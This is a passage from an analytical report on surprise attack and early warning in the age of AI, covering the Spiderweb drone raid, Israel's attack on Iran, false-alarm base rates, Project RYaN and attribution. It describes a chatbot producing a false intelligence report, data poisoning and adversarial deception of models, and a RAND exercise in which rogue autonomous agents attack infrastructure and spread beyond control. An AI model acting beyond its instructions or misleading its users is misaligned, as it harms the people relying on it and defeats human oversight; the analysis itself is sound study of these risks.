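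The loaded trucks set off between 23 and 26 May, according to Bosak, a Ukrainian journalist who worked on The Wall Street Journal's investigation of the raid. Each driver parked near a base, the roof opened by remote control, and the drones took off. The Kyiv Post reports that one driver said drones began to leave almost immediately after he pulled into a car park about 10 kilometres from Belaya.

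The warning time for the raid depends, as ever, on when one starts counting. Russia had a year and a half from the start of planning and 6 to 9 days from the departure of the trucks. If the drones flew at 100 kilometres an hour, which is an assumption, the time from launch to impact at Belaya was

10 km ÷ 100 km/h = 6 minutes.

In those six minutes somebody at the roadside had to understand what was happening and alert the base, and the base had to respond. The drivers say they called the police and tried to shoot the drones down themselves (The Insider, *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb*, 2026). Russia's Pantsir and S-300 air defence systems did not stop the raid, because they were poorly suited to small drones that took off just outside the fence.

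### The signs that Russia missed

Russian officials had an early chance to discover the plot. The FSB questioned the two main organisers, a married couple named Artem and Kateryna Tymofeyev, for three hours when they returned to Russia, then let them go, according to UNITED24 Media. The couple then rented a warehouse, bought trucks and assembled the drones. Ukraine's security service also had to get battery units into Russia despite sanctions, but its officers had learned how to do this from fighting smugglers.

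The clearest sign of Operation Spiderweb came about 300 kilometres into a 3,200-kilometre journey, when a driver noticed that a cabin roof had shifted, looked inside and found the drones. According to Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, the driver telephoned Artem Tymofeyev, who consulted the head of the security service and then said that the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for watching wildlife. The explosives were not visible. The driver believed the story and repaired the roof with the help of a local tractor driver.

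Another truck exploded, but accounts differ on when. According to Forces News' summary of the investigation, the driver complained of electrical trouble and then stopped answering calls, and the Ukrainians later learned that a fire and explosion had killed him. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) places the explosion on a highway in the Amur region during the launch. That would have been too late to serve as a warning, but if the truck exploded earlier, police may have had drone wreckage to examine while the other trucks were still on the road.

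Interrogating the drivers would probably have revealed little. Investigators held the four survivors for more than 15 months, and in September 2026 a Moscow court released them after prosecutors found insufficient evidence that they were involved.

The missed signs were traces of smuggling, unrelated to AI, and each had an innocent or merely criminal explanation. A Russian analyst would have needed to connect a questioned couple, a new haulage firm and a lorry driver's odd discovery, but no official ever heard about the discovery.

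### How much of the raid was autonomous

Ukraine's raid on Russia used 117 drones and the same number of pilots, President Volodymyr Zelensky said, according to Axios' *How Ukraine's "Spiderweb" ensnared Russia* (2025). The pilots worked from outside Russia, and their commands and the drones' video travelled over Russia's 4G mobile network, which hid the radio link among ordinary phone traffic. The network operator might have noticed dozens of modems sending live video from one roadside if it had been watching for that.

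Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* reports that, according to the security service, drones that lost their signal switched to AI and continued along planned routes. The service's planners had also studied museum examples of the Russian aircraft to find their weak points. CSIS thinks it likely that pictures from this work trained software to help pilots aim, but found no public confirmation that any drone completed a strike by itself. CEPA also found no direct evidence of AI guidance in the final approach. People probably flew most of the raid, with software as a fallback that some drones may have needed.

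Spiderweb was easier to defend against than an attack by drones that need no network. Russia missed it even though it depended on Russian phone masts, and could in principle have stopped much of it by switching off the masts around the bases. CSIS recommends measures to keep enemies off mobile networks, but these would not stop drones that can operate without one.

### What the raid destroyed

Ukraine says that the drones hit 41 aircraft, and its security service has at times said that they destroyed all 41, a third of Russia's strategic aviation. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 and destroyed around 10, according to Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A German general estimated that the raid damaged more than a dozen, including about 10 per cent of the strategic bomber fleet (StratNews Global's *Germany Says Ukrainian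 Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia’s Strategic Bombers*). In October, Russia's security services said that the raid had done no significant harm, which Ukraine rejected (Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU dismisses Russian 'Spiderweb' operation claims as cover for battlefield failures*, 2025).

The American figure is probably nearest the truth. It comes from an ally with good satellites and no reason to play down the damage, and images of individual bases are consistent with it. For example, defence analysts at Janes identified four destroyed Tu-95MS bombers and a transport aircraft at one base in radar images taken two days later. Losing ten aircraft is still serious because Russia no longer makes the Tu-95. But the raid was not decisive, since it left Russia's nuclear missiles and submarines untouched.

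### Israel's attack on Iran

Twelve days later Israel began a much larger attack in a similar way. Its agents had spent months smuggling parts for hundreds of small drones into Iran in suitcases, trucks and shipping containers, according to FDD's *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025). This account relies on unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted to make Israel's spies look formidable.

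Ukraine attacked Russia with drones alone, but Israel used drones against Iran to prepare for an attack by aircraft. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* describes drones striking air defence radars and communications sites, followed within minutes by more than 200 fighter aircraft. The people who would have received a warning were among the first targets. According to FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), the first strikes killed the chief of Iran's general staff, the head of the Revolutionary Guards and the commanders of its missile, drone and air defence forces.

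Iran should have had more time than Russia. At the speed of an airliner, jets would have taken about an hour and forty minutes to fly the roughly 1,500 kilometres from Israel to Tehran, and air defence radars are built to detect large aircraft. The drones attacked the radars from close by, which removed some of the warning that the jets' long flight would otherwise have given. The sudden loss of several radars is also a warning, but Iran had only minutes to act on it.

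In both attacks, the launch met most of the criteria for missile detection. It began at a definite moment, and a swarm of armed drones is plainly hostile. But the drones gave off nothing that a distant sensor could detect, and they were launched too close to their targets for air defences that had been placed to meet weapons from far away.

### What a disarming strike would require

The most serious case is a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. Drones like Ukraine's, which carry 1.6 kilograms of explosive, can burn through an aircraft's skin but would not damage a missile silo. AI Frontiers argues that such a strike has been out of reach mainly because of its cost, which AI could reduce by automating much of the engineering. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* examines the idea in more detail for the mid-2030s.

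The attacker would have to do several things within minutes of each other, because success at one would alert the forces that remained.

| What the attacker must do | How AI might help | What the victim could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Find and follow every submarine at sea | Cheaper satellites and better underwater drones; software to sort the data | Satellite launches over months or years; perhaps a drone near a submarine |
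| Track mobile launchers | Faster recognition of vehicles in radar images | Satellites overhead, and any aircraft or drones nearby |
| Defeat launch on warning | Finding flaws in warning and command software; planning | Submarines off the coast, jamming, failed sensors or links |
| Destroy silos, bases and airfields | More accurate guidance | Missile plumes and radar tracks |
| Intercept whatever survives | Cheaper interceptors | Years of building and launching |

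The signs in the last row are the hardest to hide. Pimpale counts only 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, and thinks an attacker might need around 100,000 more in orbit. No state could launch that many without others noticing, though it could call them defensive. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would take two to five years to turn that lead into a working first strike. That would leave time for capability warning, if the victim understood what the parts were for.

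The victim would have much less to observe if the targets were its submarines. AI Frontiers describes two ways of finding submarines from space. Radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake, and laser pulses can reach submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Both methods give only a momentary position. Following a submarine continuously would take underwater drones, which are not yet autonomous enough. A crew might hear a drone that stayed close for weeks, particularly if it used active sonar, which sends out sound. A quiet drone that only listened would be much harder to notice.

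Radar satellites send out pulses, so a launcher crew with a suitable receiver could tell when a satellite was illuminating its position. The crew could not tell whether anyone had recognised its truck in the resulting image, which is the step that AI would speed up.

Mobile launchers have escaped attack before. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes in 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) reports that the official survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher, and that most of the objects hit seem to have been decoys or ordinary lorries.

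Sensors have improved a great deal since then. Loss discusses a calculation by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of North Korea's roads, on up to 50 passes a day. If the passes were evenly spaced, the gap between them would be

24 × 60 ÷ 50 ≈ 29 minutes,

in which a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel about 19 kilometres. To close the gaps, Lieber and Press add eight drones, four of which would have to fly inside North Korea. Those four are something that North Korea's air defences might detect.

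Loss replied that a system can photograph a launcher without recognising it, and doubted that AI could recognise launchers reliably enough. Image recognition has improved so much since 2019 that this part of the objection is now much weaker. Another part still holds, because an attacker cannot prove that the system works against a real enemy without starting the war, and one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage.

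Israel's campaign provides newer evidence for both sides. According to FPRI, Israeli drones stayed over Iran and found many mobile launchers, some shortly before they fired. But Israel was still hunting launchers on the tenth day, even though it controlled the air and did not need to destroy them all at once.

Surprise would make the attacker's task easier. Pimpale points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and that most bombers and submarines are also at known bases. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Without a preceding crisis, the victim would also lack the political warning that usually prompts a government to disperse its forces.

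Even so, an adversary might notice the preparations. In a scenario Lieber and Press published in 2006, the United States would gather enough submarines for an attack on Russia by keeping some at sea longer than scheduled while others left on time. To Russia, a few submarines would appear overdue. Pimpale warns that the more submarines there were, the more likely Russia would be to discover one, and doubts that the United States could ready three quarters of its bombers without Russian satellites detecting it.

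### Would existing sensors be enough?

There is a strong argument that none of this calls for a new kind of detector. Even if software finds a silo, a weapon still has to hit it, and a missile's exhaust is just as hot whether a person or a program chose the target. Lieber and Press counted 799 points to strike in Russia and 2,890 warheads to strike them with. Satellites would detect an attack on that scale within moments, and officers would find it easier to believe than the warning of five missiles that Petrov dismissed. Pimpale accepts much of this argument and rates defeating launch on warning as the part of a first strike that depends least on AI.

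The argument holds for large numbers of long-range missiles, but it is weaker for weapons that an attacker has chosen because existing sensors miss them. Those sensors could miss cruise missiles before anyone worried about AI, and they could also miss small drones launched from nearby, as used in Spiderweb. Pimpale suggests more exotic weapons, including missiles with smokeless fuel, which might get past Russia's satellites today, and warheads in orbit disguised as a data centre. These are guesses, and the orbital weapon would break the Outer Space Treaty and require the attacker to hide a large project for years.

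Sensors can also detect an attack at launch and still leave too little time to respond, as they would if a submarine fired missiles from close to the coast. Better launch sensors would not add the time needed. Defenders would have to notice the submarine's approach or decide faster.

The attacker might disable the sensors first. Israel did this to air defence radars, and missile warning radars are also large, fixed and few. Satellites are much safer. Some American warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, and Pimpale notes that a missile fired at a satellite there from the ground would be visible and slow to arrive. The attacker would need powerful lasers, or weapons already in orbit nearby. A cyberattack might disable the sensors more quietly, but the attacker could not rehearse it on the real system without risking discovery, which would put the victim on alert.

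Losing only the radars could still matter, because the United States requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, and the radars could no longer confirm the satellites' report. Commanders might reasonably treat the loss of several radars at once as confirmation, but they could be wrong. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American warning radars, and for a time leaders thought the Soviet Union was jamming them. Disabling the sensors would therefore be more likely to delay a response than to hide the attack, but the attacker may need only a few minutes' delay.

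The other reply is that a country may not know its submarines are being tracked. A president who wrongly believed they were safe might wait out a missile warning instead of launching from the silos, and lose both the submarines and the silos. Launch detection cannot correct that belief, but analysts might if they noticed signs of the tracking satellites and drones months earlier.

Destroying silos, airfields and garrisons takes weapons that fly, but a torpedo or an armed underwater drone can sink a submarine, and neither has a plume for satellites to detect. Missile submarines keep radio silence on patrol, so their owner might not notice the loss of one for days. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and usually only one or two of these are at sea, so an attacker could do most of what is needed to disarm Britain without launching a missile. Sensors that can detect a quiet drone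 following a submarine would therefore add more to existing warning systems than another satellite that watches for launches.

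## False alarms, deception and the problem of knowing who acted

Suppose a submarine's crew hears a quiet drone behind them. They still have to work out whether it is mapping the seabed, practising, or waiting for an order to attack, and they may have no idea whose it is. With better microphones, they would have heard the drone sooner but known no more about its purpose or owner. Most of the signs described so far are similarly ambiguous, and an adversary who knows what the other side is watching for can make them more so.

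### Detecting an event and understanding it

*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, separates warning from interpretation. Computers keep speeding up warning, which is notice that something unusual is happening. Interpretation, which means judging intentions, weighing rival explanations and consulting allies, is much harder to speed up. The commentary's example is a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after the island's new president took office. Taiwan reported the ships and aircraft, but governments could not be sure whether the exercise was a political signal, a threat or preparation for war.

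Governments often take precautions before they understand what is happening, because a precaution requires less confidence than a conclusion. A government that is unsure may raise its readiness or send out more reconnaissance aircraft, and its rival may respond by putting its own forces on alert. The first government's analysts then cannot easily tell whether the rival is reacting to those precautions or was planning an attack all along. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes the nuclear version of this problem, in which a state preparing to strike first might look much like a state preparing to retaliate because it fears a strike.

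The opening of the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 suggests that even good tracking of military forces can leave it unclear whether and when they will attack. The Chinese firm MizarVision, which uses AI to analyse satellite images and ship and aircraft data, claims to have located American weapons in the Middle East before the fighting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The claim comes from the firm's own advertising, and the firm does not disclose its data sources. But if the claim is even roughly true, anyone with similar data could have seen the build-up. The first strikes still achieved tactical surprise and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and an estimated 40 officials, according to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*. Talks on Iran's nuclear programme were under way at the time, so an analyst could reasonably have thought the build-up was meant to put pressure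 on Iran in the negotiations.

### Why surprise keeps happening

The classic study of surprise attack is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and Wohlstetter found that the United States had plenty of signals, her term for clues to a particular danger. But they were mixed with much more noise, or clues that pointed somewhere else or nowhere. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, area by area. In hindsight the request looks like planning for an air raid, but Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too, and American officers had reasons to treat it as routine spying.

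Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Army detected the Japanese aircraft but misidentified them. Two soldiers at a radar station on Oahu picked them up about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell, but the officer who took their call assumed the planes were American bombers arriving from California.

Richard Betts argued in a 1978 essay, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that no reform can end intelligence failures. The evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and leaders tend to fit it to what they already expect. Making a warning system more sensitive reduces missed attacks but produces more false alarms, and people learn to discount it. Israel put its forces on alert in the spring of 1973, when Egypt seemed about to attack, but no attack came. That October, Israeli intelligence rated the chance of war as low until the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

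AI should help more with the problem Wohlstetter described than with the one Betts described. Software could have read every intercepted message in 1941 and picked out the request to Honolulu, which overworked translators could not do reliably. But it might well have picked out the requests about other ports too, and an officer would still have had to decide which mattered.

### Project RYaN

In 1981 the Soviet Union began Project RYaN, the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in its history, according to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*. The project, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", combined computer analysis with reports from agents to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear strike. The foreign intelligence branch of East Germany's Stasi took part.

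The agents worked from lists of indicators, which are observable signs that an attack is more likely but not proof of one. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) grouped them under headings such as political and military activity and the work of intelligence services. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, there were 292 indicators, and many concerned offices and buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot.

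A crowded car park late at night might mean officials are planning a war, but it might also mean a budget dispute or a crisis elsewhere. More indicators of this kind help less than they seem to, because one innocent event can set off dozens of them. A large military exercise would fill the car park, lengthen working hours at the Pentagon and increase radio traffic, and a clerk who counted these as three separate signs of war would be counting the exercise three times.

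The Soviet computer model gave weights to more than 40,000 elements, according to a declassified American review quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. It compared the strength of the two sides. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Soviet leaders were meant to use it to determine when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit material that matched their leaders' fears. The model produced worrying results from this material, and the leaders took them as evidence that their fears were justified. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more inclined to trust a number.

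Historians disagree about how close RYaN came to causing a war. Some regard NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983 as the most dangerous event of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis. Others think RYaN did not begin to operate until 1984, which would be too late for it to have warned of an attack during the exercise. Most of the newly released Stasi and KGB files do not mention the exercise, so they do not settle the matter. The evidence that RYaN nearly started a war is therefore weak. RYaN is better supported as an example of how a warning system can produce data that reflects its owners' fears, though much of this account comes from an American review of Soviet behaviour.

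### What one alarm is worth

Even without deception, a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 10,000, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet weeks. These numbers are only illustrative, but they favour the detector.

Over 10,000 weeks, or about 192 years, one would expect a single attack, which the detector would almost certainly catch. One would also expect about 100 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore about 1 in 100. The exact calculation divides the chance of a true alarm by the chance of any alarm:

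(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent.

An alarm has made an attack about a hundred times more likely than it was before, and an attack is still very unlikely.

A second detector of the same quality improves matters greatly if it is independent, which means that a false alarm from one detector makes a false alarm from the other no more likely. Both would then raise a false alarm in the same week only once in 10,000 quiet weeks. If both alarms sound, the chance of an attack is

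(0.0001 × 0.99²) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99² + 0.9999 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.495, or about 50 per cent.

A third independent alarm would raise it to about 99 per cent. This is the mathematical case for the American rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm a missile attack.

The gain depends entirely on the two detectors being independent. In the next table, the second detector always catches 99 per cent of the attacks that the first one catches, but it becomes increasingly likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

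| Chance that the second detector repeats a false alarm from the first | Chance of an attack when both alarms sound |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent (independent) | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 1 per cent |

In the last row, the second detector adds nothing. Repeated reports from a single source also add nothing. In 1983 the Soviet system reported five launches to Petrov, but sunlight on clouds probably caused all five reports, so the last four did not confirm the first.

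AI could make false confirmation of this kind more common. Two warning models from different companies may have been trained on largely the same text and may use the same satellite images, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Two allied governments may each report the same danger because both rely on one informant. An official who receives two matching reports has to find out what each is based on, and that can take longer than the time available to respond.

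The odds also change with the political situation. A crisis may make an attack more likely, but it also makes false alarms more common, because both sides are moving forces and taking precautions. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100 a week and the false alarm rate stayed the same, a single alarm would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack. If the detector instead raised a false alarm in 10 per cent of weeks without an attack, the chance would be 9 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, in a crisis or outside one, so an official's estimate after an alarm depends partly on what they believed before it.

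States also differ in which error they fear more. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack because they doubt their warning systems would detect a sudden strike on their nuclear forces. A government that sets its detectors to avoid missing attacks has to accept more false alarms.

### No first strikes to learn from

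A detector's owner can count its false alarms fairly easily by running it through quiet weeks. The 99 per cent detection rate in the example can't be tested, because no state has ever launched a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed opponent. Horowitz and colleagues say that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably indicates such an attack. Analysts who write rules for a warning program therefore have to guess the signs. A program that learns from examples has no such attacks to learn from, and can at best report that something is unusual.

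Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, compare this with weather forecasting. Cyclones are rare, but they are extensions of ordinary storms, about which meteorologists have huge amounts of data. Wars do not grow out of ordinary diplomacy in such a regular way. Most conflict datasets have a few dozen to a few hundred cases, while a good model would ideally be trained on tens of thousands. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite the American military's Raven Sentry, which predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, as a success for AI, but the Taliban attacked often enough to provide plenty of examples.

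Simulation could supply some of the missing cases, and Balakrishnan and colleagues propose it as a later stage of development. But the designers of a simulated first strike have to decide what it looks like, so a model trained on it will learn their assumptions. Another proposal is to give a model only the information that analysts had before Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001, and see whether it predicts what followed. Today's language models have been trained on accounts of these attacks, so it would be hard to know whether a correct answer came from the evidence or from the training data.

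In April 2025 Balakrishnan and colleagues found no AI system that could reliably predict when and where conflicts would break out. Models have improved a great deal since then and may now forecast much better. Better reasoning helps models use the evidence, but it does not create a record of events that have never happened. A leader may also have told no one about a decision to attack, or may not have decided yet.

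AI is more useful to warning analysts in less ambitious roles. It can track far more indicators than people can, set out the possible consequences of a shock soon after it occurs, and watch regions that usually get little attention from intelligence agencies. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that analysts use several models with different data and methods, compare the results, and treat each as one piece of evidence rather than as finished intelligence, but an American analyst did the opposite in 2026.

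### How a chatbot nearly caused the boarding of a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the American military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on four anonymous sources, reported in September that this was wrong.

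The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Officers were used to trusting reports in this format.

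Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used AI to produce its contents and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

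The operation was stopped after people checked the report's conclusion against the evidence behind it. Nobody has said publicly why they did this at that point, or what checks the report had already passed. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the US government has no single standard for verifying the output of its various AI tools. The late check may therefore have been one official's good judgement rather than a routine step.

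The analyst could have made the same check. The report appeared to have two kinds of support, public information and intercepted messages, but one chatbot had combined them, and a mistake at that point affected everything after it. In the earlier table's terms, this was one detector that looked like two. A person who read the manifest without the chatbot would have been a second detector. The low base rate was also a reason for doubt, since very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons.

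Automation bias, the tendency to surrender one's own judgement to a system that is usually right, already occurs with older machines. Horowitz and colleagues report that people in flight simulators with very good but imperfect automation missed problems it did not flag, and followed it even when their training suggested danger. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect information from their radar system.

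A chatbot may be more persuasive than a radar screen because it adds a fluent explanation. CNN's sources said this was not the first such error in the intelligence agencies. They also said that AI had put analysts under pressure to report faster and that younger analysts especially were inclined to trust it, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used the department's AI service within five months. At that scale, even a very low error rate would produce many mistaken reports.

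In another case from the same war, nobody caught the mistake in time, and an American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. A letter from three senators asking for investigations of both incidents cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes people familiar with the campaign who blame human error instead. Whichever account is right, a commander needed someone to check the target against current evidence before launch, because the old information led to the same result whether it came from a person or a program.

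### How an adversary can deceive a warning system

The Chinese ship's crew were not trying to mislead anyone. An attacker would be, and could work on either of the detector's two errors.

An adversary can make the alarm worthless by setting it off repeatedly. Raising the rate of false alarms from 1 per cent of quiet weeks to 10 per cent cuts the chance that a single alarm is real from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Egypt held repeated exercises along the Suez Canal before it attacked in October 1973, and the last one was cover for the attack. A program that learned what was normal from the earlier exercises would have ignored the preparations for the attack, even if nobody had hacked it.

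The other method is to keep the alarm silent. If the detector in the example catches 99 per cent of attacks, the chance of an attack during a week without an alarm is about 1 in a million. If the attacker has found a way to halve that rate, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. The owner sees a silent detector in both cases and, without real attacks to test it on, may never learn that it has become less reliable.

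Deception can make several sources of evidence misleading at once. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade Germany that they would land near Calais, and German commanders kept strong forces there for weeks after the Normandy landings. Evidence from several kinds of source is normally more reliable, but the Allies controlled all of these. Similarly, two sensors that respond differently to sunlight on clouds may still fail together if an adversary has studied both. To mislead analysts tracking AI development, a state could fit an empty hall with chillers and heaters so that it looked like a large data centre in satellite images and took up their time.

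Planting false data costs less than building dummy tanks. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* reports that early in the Iran war, social media accounts spread false pictures, some of them AI-generated, of a missile strike on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. According to The Debrief, the American military replied that Iran had fired at the ship but that the missiles "didn't even come close". American commanders could check with the ship, but a third country using software to scan social media for signs of escalation could not, and its software might have counted hundreds of copies of one fake as hundreds of separate reports.

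Deceivers can also target the AI itself. They can make small changes to an image or signal that cause a model to misidentify it with high confidence, or they can corrupt the data used to train the model, known as data poisoning. Horowitz and colleagues described both as weaknesses of machine learning in 2019 and said the first had no complete solution. In 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues still listed detecting poisoned data as a critical challenge. Using several models is only a partial defence, since an image that fools one model often fools others trained on similar data.

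Published research could mislead analysts too. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had suddenly stopped publishing. A government that wanted to avoid revealing a secret program this way could have its scientists go on publishing minor results in the same field. It could also release exaggerated results to make a rival waste money or hesitate to attack. Exaggerated claims are harder to sustain now that others can try to reproduce a published method, but nobody can reproduce work that a state says it is keeping secret. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) sensibly conclude in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a lack of published breakthroughs should not reassure anyone, because a state that had made one would try to hide it.

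Deception also creates work and risk for the deceiver. People have to maintain every false trail, and they can talk or make mistakes. A victim who discovers one decoy will look at the others more carefully.

### Working out who did it

Attributing an attack usually means tracing it from the machine that did the damage to the person or program that controlled it, then to whoever gave the orders, and finally to what they wanted. There tends to be less evidence at each step. Generous and colleagues, of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics, which traces a bomb's material to its source, leave an attacker little hope of escaping blame. They think AI might change this through attacks that are very hard to trace and disinformation that points to someone else.

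| Who acted | What investigators might find | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| A state's own forces | Tools and methods from earlier operations; intercepted orders | Another state can copy the tools |
| A proxy, such as a criminal group that a state supports | Money, targets or protection from the state | The state can deny involvement, or the group may have gone further than its sponsor wanted |
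| An AI system acting unbidden | A trail to a company or laboratory, but no order to attack | It looks like a state attack that the state is denying |

A cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea shows how an attacker can plant evidence. Its malware disrupted the games' website and wireless network during the opening ceremony. The malware contained traces that matched the work of North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security firm Kaspersky later showed that one of these matches was a forgery. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

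Investigators did eventually reach an answer, as they often do. Slow attribution still allows for punishment, so it can deter an attacker who expects to face the victim afterwards. But it does not help a government that has to decide within minutes or hours what to defend and whom to call. Time spent on attribution reduces usable warning time, at least when the government cannot respond without knowing who is responsible.

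The case in the third row of the table is new. In most earlier attacks, someone had wanted the attack to happen, so investigators could ask who stood to gain. If a system has exceeded its instructions, that question may lead them to the wrong suspect. Finding the system's owner does not show that anyone wanted the attack either, because the owner may not know what the system did. OpenAI was unaware of its own agents' actions for a week. Generous and colleagues add that a powerful system outside anyone's control might not respond to threats at all. A government could then identify the attacker correctly and still be unable to deter it.

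### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has run an exercise to test how American policymakers might behave in this position, described in *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran it four times over two months from the spring of 2025, with 11 to 14 participants in each run and 50 in all. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser, and had two hours to advise the president.

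The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players had no information about who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories, for reasons nobody knew.

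In every run, the players spent part of the first turn debating who had done it, because their advice depended on the answer.

| If the attacker was | Players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war, and moving to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desired member |
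| A rogue AI | Locking down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation against a rogue AI. If the government blamed China for a rogue AI's actions, it would turn a necessary partner into an opponent, and China's military preparations in response would seem to confirm the accusation.

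The players did not know who was responsible for the attack, so they looked for what they called no-regret options, which would make sense whoever it was. They proposed strengthening the cyber defences of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They doubted that the government could carry out some of these measures, because it had no good list of which systems to disconnect first and no ready way to get private companies to shut down particular machines.

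However, players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack and to identify an AI agent's origin or owner quickly. Many thought that the government would need help from AI companies to do either.

The exercise is better evidence about what policymakers would want to know than about what a real government would do. The players spent two hours on it and risked nothing. RAND designed the scenario to explore the loss of control over AI. Small changes to the scenario between runs also make the four groups harder to compare. In the second turn, the players received a confirmed answer about who had acted, which a real government might not have after a week. RAND suggests that future runs could give players a tool for rapid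 attribution, which would begin to show how much difference such a tool makes. It would also be worth giving some groups a confident but wrong answer, because the analyst who reported on the Chinese ship was confident and wrong.

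## Whether early warning calms a crisis or speeds it up

A state that learns of a possible attack can hide its forces, telephone its rival or strike first. The rival may react to any of these, or just to knowing that it is being watched. Early warning could therefore prevent a war or start one, and strategists have argued both cases since the 1950s.

### Why warning should calm a crisis

A first strike is tempting largely because of surprise. An attacker who catches bombers on the ground and submarines in port will destroy more than one whose victim had a day's notice, so a reliable warning system reduces what the attacker can expect to gain. This assumes that the victim can protect itself in the time available, and that the attacker knows the victim will be warned.

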